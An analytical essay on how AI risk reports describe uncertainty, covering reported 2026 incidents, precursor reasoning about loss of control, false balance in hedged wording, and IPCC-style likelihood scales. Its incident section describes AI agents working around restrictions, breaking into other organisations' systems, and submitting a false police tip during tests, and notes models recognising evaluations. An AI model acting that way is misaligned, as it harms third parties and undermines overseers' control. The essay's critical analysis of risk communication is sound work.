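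Sceptics can fairly object that telling a model to succeed at all costs invites it to break rules, and that researchers who run many such tests will tend to publish the striking results. Bengio and colleagues also report that the models could not reliably complete key steps towards copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

Other laboratory findings are harder to attribute to the instructions. For example, models now often recognise that they are being tested, an ability developers did not ask for.

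### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Until this year, someone could accept all the laboratory results and still doubt that anything similar would happen outside the laboratory.

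In October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but according to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

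These incidents happened, and there is little doubt that AI systems took the actions. Their frequency is unknown. To estimate it, an outsider would need to know how many test runs passed without trouble and how many incidents nobody noticed. The two-month delay in Philadelphia suggests that some incidents may have gone unnoticed.

The European Union's response adds little information about the danger. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the European Commission had questioned both companies. Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under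 human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because the law exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests.

An investigation would examine whether the companies assessed and reduced risks as the law requires. Neither a fine nor a decision that research is exempt would establish whether the models were safe or were trying to escape human control. The inquiries concern the summer's incidents, so they are not further evidence that such incidents are common.

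### What precursors show about a catastrophe

Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control over AI, so the case for taking it seriously rests on precursors, smaller events that resemble an early stage of it. An incident should change someone's mind less if it would probably have happened even with no catastrophe coming.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that AI development will end in a permanent loss of control. If break-ins like those of 2026 were 90% likely in that case and 60% likely otherwise, news of them should raise the estimate only to about 1.5%. If they were only 10% likely otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about how likely such break-ins would be without a permanent loss of control.

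Sceptics think it is high. Companies trained agents to be good at hacking and ran them in test environments with weak security and a way to reach the internet, so some break-ins were to be expected whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity. People ended the incidents, and the damage was small. Nothing in the accounts shows an agent that pursued a goal of its own for months, copied itself to safety or resisted a serious attempt to stop it. Tighter security might prevent most repeats.

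People who are alarmed can answer that these failures occurred at two of the companies that know most about the danger, and that reassurances have quickly gone out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents lost track of long tasks and so could not operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. In November, the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Agents are clearly closer to having one of the abilities they lacked, although completing longer tasks is not the same as evading control.

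Near misses are useful in aviation because investigators have records of both near misses and crashes, and can estimate how often one leads to the other. They can't make that estimate for AI catastrophes. If ten similar and independent incidents had all ended harmlessly, the chance of a catastrophe in each could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, or it could be one in a billion. Ten harmless incidents with the models of 2026 would also provide little evidence about more capable ones.

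The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get past their developers' restrictions in the real world, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require several further steps. Bengio and colleagues thought the research could not yet show whether today's behaviour would develop into a loss of control as models improve, and the summer's events have not settled that question.

A fall in jobs for 22-year-olds could likewise be the first sign of mass unemployment, or a period of adjustment like those that followed earlier automation. It is inconsistent to treat the fall in jobs as an obvious sign of mass unemployment while dismissing the break-ins as speculation, or the reverse.

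### The evidence by risk

| Risk | Has it happened? | Is its frequency known? | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | Poorly | AI is often involved; the extra fraud is unknown |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Partly, from surveys | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Poorly outside experiments | Yes in experiments; hard to trace in real decisions |
| Manipulation | Yes | Poorly | Yes in experiments; disputed in elections |
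| Unreliable answers | Yes | In tests, but not the resulting harm | Usually clear |
| Harm to chatbot users | Yes | Poorly | Disputed in the gravest cases |
| Privacy violations | Yes | Poorly | AI extends older kinds of surveillance |
| Environmental damage | Yes | Poorly | Yes |
| Job losses | Yes, for some groups | Partly | Probably in part |
| Mass unemployment | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
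| Cyberattacks with AI | Yes | Poorly | AI is often involved; the extra attacks are unknown |
| Biological or chemical attack | No known case | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Agents that evade restrictions | Yes | No | Yes, along with weak security |
| Permanent loss of control | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The clearest change since the January 2025 report is that cyberattacks are now an established harm. Harm to employment is only partly established, because job losses among young people are measurable but their cause is still disputed. Loss of control no longer fits in a single category, since limited incidents are now on record but permanent loss of control remains a prediction. The status of biological attacks has not changed, although the laboratory evidence is more worrying than it was in January 2025. Bias and privacy harms are as well established as they were then.

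## Whether the same hedged wording for every risk is false balance

If a report says that AI "could" help criminals commit fraud and "could" help someone carry out a biological attack, readers can't tell from that word that AI already helps with fraud, while there is no known case of it helping with a biological attack.

"Could" and similar hedges, such as "may" and "experts disagree", have at least four meanings in AI risk reports. Each calls for a different response:

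| What the hedge may mean | Example | What an official might do next |
|---|---|---|
| The harm happens, but nobody has counted it | Scams with cloned voices | Pay for a survey of victims |
| The harm happens, but people dispute its cause | Fewer jobs for young workers | Pay for a study with a comparison group |
| The harm has not happened and is improbable | Human extinction caused by AI next year | Prepare a contingency plan |
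| Experts are split | Permanent loss of control | Ask what they disagree about |

An official who reads the same "could" four times has to guess which row applies each time. If they always take it to mean "unlikely", they will put off the survey of fraud victims, and if they always take it to mean "happening but uncounted", they will look for victims of an event that hasn't occurred.

### Hedges on four risks in three summaries

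The executive summaries of the 2025 safety report, its 2026 edition and the UN panel's preliminary report all cover fraud, jobs, biological misuse and loss of control. The table shows the main hedge used for each risk and, in italics, what it seems to mean.

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 | UN, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Reliable statistics are lacking: *uncounted* | Data on how common and severe it is are limited: *uncounted* | AI "may" let novices commit it: *unclear* |
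| Labour | Many people "could" lose jobs, but many economists expect new ones: *experts split* | Economists disagree about the size of the effect: *experts split* | AI risks displacing workers unless there is investment in skills and institutions: *depends on policy* |
| Biological misuse | Much of the research is classified: *evidence missing* | Developers "could not exclude" that models would help novices: *evidence missing* | The same "may" as for fraud: *unclear* |
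| Loss of control | Some experts find it implausible and others likely: *experts split* | Current systems lack the abilities but are improving: *not yet possible* | There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey, and some already don't: *seen on a small scale, future unknown* |

The two safety reports do not hedge every risk in the same way. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues state flatly that people are misusing AI for scams and fraud, and express doubt only about the numbers. Their sentence on manipulation is a good model because it separately states that real-world use is documented, that it is not yet widespread, and that it may increase. In 2025 Bengio similarly distinguished whether privacy violations happen from how often they happen. The key findings list them as well established, and the summary adds that researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations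 linked to general-purpose AI.

The clearest case of uniform hedging is in the UN summary, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that advanced abilities "may allow novice private actors" to misuse AI for fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. The same "may" covers both recorded crimes, such as fraud, and hypothetical attacks. It can fairly be read as applying to the novices and not to the crimes, but fraud appears nowhere else in the summary, so a minister who reads only the summary never learns that it is happening. The panel is more direct in the summary's preceding paragraph, where it states without a "may" that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is circulating more often and that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks.

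Only five of the 12 hedges in the table fit one of the four meanings. None is used mainly to mean that a harm is improbable, although many readers would probably take "could" that way. None is used mainly to mean that the cause is disputed either, though the cause is in doubt for two of the four risks. Bengio and colleagues report "some signs" of falling demand for young workers in exposed occupations, but a reader can't tell whether the fall is small, badly measured or due to something other than AI. Both safety reports acknowledge that nobody has good totals for fraud, but their summaries don't mention that nobody knows how much of it would have happened without AI.

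The 12 passages contain no numerical probabilities. The closest the writers come to giving one themselves is the 2026 statement that AI "will likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the summary gives no number for "likely".

The 2026 summary also gives less information than the 2025 summary about how likely loss of control is. The 2025 summary reports that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. The 2026 summary defines loss of control, explains that current systems can't cause it, and describes how models are improving, but it gives no indication of the probability and doesn't mention that experts disagree about it.

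### Two complaints about the wording

AI ethics researchers can object that hedging makes recorded harms look doubtful. Criminals have already used cloned voices to steal from companies, so saying that AI "may" enable fraud understates the evidence. A company that wants to avoid regulation can quote a report's statement that statistics are lacking and omit its admission that the harm is common. Hedging every risk the same way also makes conjecture look better supported, because "AI may help criminals commit fraud" and "AI may help novices make a pathogen" look like findings of the same kind. This is false balance if readers come away thinking that the evidence for both is equally strong. Readers could easily get that impression from the UN sentence, but mostly not from the 2025 and 2026 passages on fraud.

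AI safety researchers can object to the phrase "experts disagree" because disagreement about a severe danger is itself a reason for concern. Two film critics can disagree without either being wrong, and nobody has to act on it. But if three out of ten inspectors thought a bridge was about to fall, the council would close it, and it would be odd to report only that the inspectors disagreed.

The 2025 key findings best illustrate this complaint. One sentence groups mass job losses, hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and says that some experts think such risks are decades away while others expect harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years. But experts disagree about different things for each risk. The dispute over jobs is largely about whether new work will replace the old, while the dispute over biological weapons is about how far practical obstacles would stop a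 novice.

The 2025 passage on loss of control has a subtler problem. It mentions how severe the harm could be only when describing the third group's opinion. Readers could easily conclude that the severity is in dispute, but the sceptics mainly doubt that loss of control will happen. Bengio and the other writers could have stated the possible severity as their own finding and presented only the likelihood as disputed.

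The critics making these two complaints seem to be on opposite sides, but they want nearly the same thing, which is for writers to say exactly what is uncertain.

### Reasons for a cautious style

One good reason for caution is that the writers have to agree on a text. The 96 experts who contributed to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Several might refuse to write that loss of control is unlikely, and others would refuse to call it likely, but everyone can accept that it "could" happen.

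The second is false precision. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, notes that most people avoid exact probabilities because they can suggest more precision than the evidence allows. If a panel gave extinction a 3% probability, people would repeat the figure for years as if someone had measured it.

These reasons justify caution, but not the same caution for every risk. Panel members would be unlikely to resign over a plain statement that criminals use AI for fraud. Experts who can't agree on a probability can still agree on how to describe their disagreement, as the three groups in the 2025 summary show. Caution about precision is a reason to give a range or say that no estimate exists, but it is a weak reason to write "could", which is compatible with any probability above zero.

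### Koehler's experiments on balanced quotation

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how seeing one expert quoted on each side affects readers. Earlier researchers had mostly compared different news articles, but Koehler gave every reader an exact count of the experts on each side.

The first three experiments, with about 740 Americans in all, used reviews of ten unnamed films. Critics had mostly praised five of them and were divided or lukewarm about the other five. All participants saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative, and estimated its overall score out of 100. One group also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and another from its most negative.

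The people who read the opposing excerpts were worse at telling good films from mediocre ones. The differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, and the largest came when Koehler made people rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. The effect on the scores was small. In the first experiment, the average gap between good and mediocre films was 34 points with the excerpts and 35 without. But the excerpts had a large effect on how much the critics seemed to agree. In the third experiment, ratings of the critics' agreement averaged 2.5 with the opposing excerpts and 3.6 without.

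The last experiment used economics, a subject closer to government policy. Each of 393 people saw one of four statements, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. About half the participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

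The comments made participants see less agreement on the two statements that most of the economists supported, but made little difference on the two that divided the economists. Participants who read the comments also distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of statement when Koehler asked whether the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

### Whether the result applies to different risks

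Koehler measured how people judge agreement on a single question, whereas a summary of AI risks covers separate questions. A sentence on fraud and a sentence on loss of control don't contradict each other, so Koehler's result doesn't show that printing them together distorts anything.

The film experiments are still relevant, because they measured how well people distinguished items with strong agreement from items without it, and an official reading a list of risks has to do the same. If every entry had one sentence from a worried expert and one from a sceptic, the official would probably find it harder to tell which risks were well established. In the economics experiment, balanced comments reduced perceived agreement where it was high. This suggests they would distort an official's view of a recorded harm, such as sexual deepfakes, more than of loss of control, on which experts are divided.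 That supports the complaint of AI ethics researchers more than that of AI safety researchers.

The effect could be larger for AI than in the experiments, because the three summaries give no counts of experts. The 2025 passage on loss of control lists three groups without giving their sizes, and a reader might assume that each includes about a third of the experts. The effect could also be smaller, because the summaries use short, neutral descriptions instead of vivid quotations. Koehler also leaves open what happens on unfamiliar subjects. People might pay more attention to experts' credentials and dismiss a few dissenters, or they might be quicker to conclude from any conflict that nobody knows.

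Later work on climate change points to a partial remedy. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. But according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed how widely experts agreed. Koehler's participants had exact figures and the opposing comments still affected them, so such a statement probably reduces the problem without removing it.

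### Two scales from climate science

The IPCC faced a similar problem because its reports range from measured temperatures to possible changes centuries away. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told its writers to separate how well supported a finding is from how probable an outcome is.

For the first question, the writers rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They have some freedom in this choice, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. They have to explain in the chapter how they reached the level.

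For the second question there is a scale of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is different from probability, since someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Writers should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence in it is high or very high, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

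Mastrandrea and colleagues let writers state a finding as plain fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. In AI reports, this rule would remove the "may" from statements about fraud. When agreement is low and evidence is limited, writers report only those two ratings and assign no confidence level. Permanent loss of control would probably fall into this group, so the IPCC's method would not produce a probability for it, only the phrase "limited evidence, low agreement", which is still more informative than "could".

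Under another rule, writers should consider judging a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another, particularly if the effect would be grave. A panel on AI risk could then express high confidence that a permanent loss of control would be disastrous while admitting that it knows little about whether one will happen, so the severity would no longer look like one group's opinion.

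Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too confident in it. They suggest that each writer write down an estimate before discussion starts. An AI panel that did this could publish the spread of its members' estimates, which would show how divided they were without making them agree on a number.

### How readers misread "likely"

A scale helps only if readers understand it the way the writers do. Budescu and colleagues tested this with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability it was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

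About 27% of readers' interpretations of phrases such as "very likely" matched the IPCC's meaning, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had already found that people's estimates departed from the IPCC's guidelines even when they had the guidelines in front of them. In the later, larger study that FERN describes, printing the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", raised the match to only about 40%.

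If a panel called continued fraud "very likely" and an AI-caused extinction "very unlikely", readers would probably take both probabilities to be closer to 50% than the panel meant. The two risks would then seem more alike, much as they would if the panel had used the same hedged wording for both.

Hedged wording can also change meaning in translation. *Lost in translation?* found that British readers' interpretations of the IPCC's probability terms differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from reader to reader. In the 25-sample study, printing the numbers next to the words made interpretations more similar across languages, so an international report has particular reason to include both.

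Budescu also wanted the IPCC to redefine its probability words to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new boundaries from American participants' answers and tested them on British and Australian participants. About 40% of the answers fit the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He also recommended letting writers narrow a range when they know more, for example "likely (65–75%)".

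People involved in the IPCC disagreed about how to respond to the study. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty and thought the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change because, in his view, officials from 195 countries had understood the existing wording and none had raised a serious objection. But people who misread a word seldom notice, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the officials understood the wording.

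### Two statements rewritten

The table shows the UN panel's statement on fraud and the 2025 statement on loss of control, both rewritten using the evidence available in late 2026. The ratings in the last row are only examples, since a panel would have to make its own.

| | Fraud with AI | Permanent loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Criminals use cloned voices and fake videos to steal money. | It has not happened. In 2026 AI agents got out of tests at two companies and broke into other organisations' systems, and people stopped them. |
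| Likelihood | It is virtually certain (99–100%) to continue next year. | There is no agreed estimate. Some experts consider it implausible and others likely. |
| Severity | Single victims have lost anything from small sums to millions. National totals are unknown. | At worst it could lead to human extinction, and people could not readily reverse it. |
| Confidence | That it happens is a fact. Confidence in any figure for how much fraud AI has added is low. | Evidence is limited and agreement is low, so no confidence level applies. |

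A summary could present each column as a short paragraph, not much longer than the ones the safety reports print now. The fraud column no longer makes a recorded crime sound hypothetical. The catastrophic-risk column still includes the experts' disagreement, but only about how likely the catastrophe is, and it distinguishes the catastrophe from the limited incident that has already happened.

More careful wording can't replace missing knowledge. A low confidence rating doesn't measure the number of fraud victims, and rewording "limited evidence, low agreement" doesn't turn it into a probability. The agreement rating also depends on whom the panel asks. Economists and AI researchers might give quite different answers about mass unemployment, and a rating scale can't be used to decide which of them are the relevant experts.

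The IPCC's likelihood scale is also too coarse for the gravest risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers every probability below 1%. That hardly matters for a minor harm, but a 0.9% chance of extinction is 900 times as large as a 0.001% chance, and both would get the same label. A panel with good enough evidence to tell them apart would need to print the numbers.

Separating severity from likelihood also doesn't settle how to compare stolen savings with a danger to people not yet born, so two ministers could accept every line of the rewritten table and still fund different teams.
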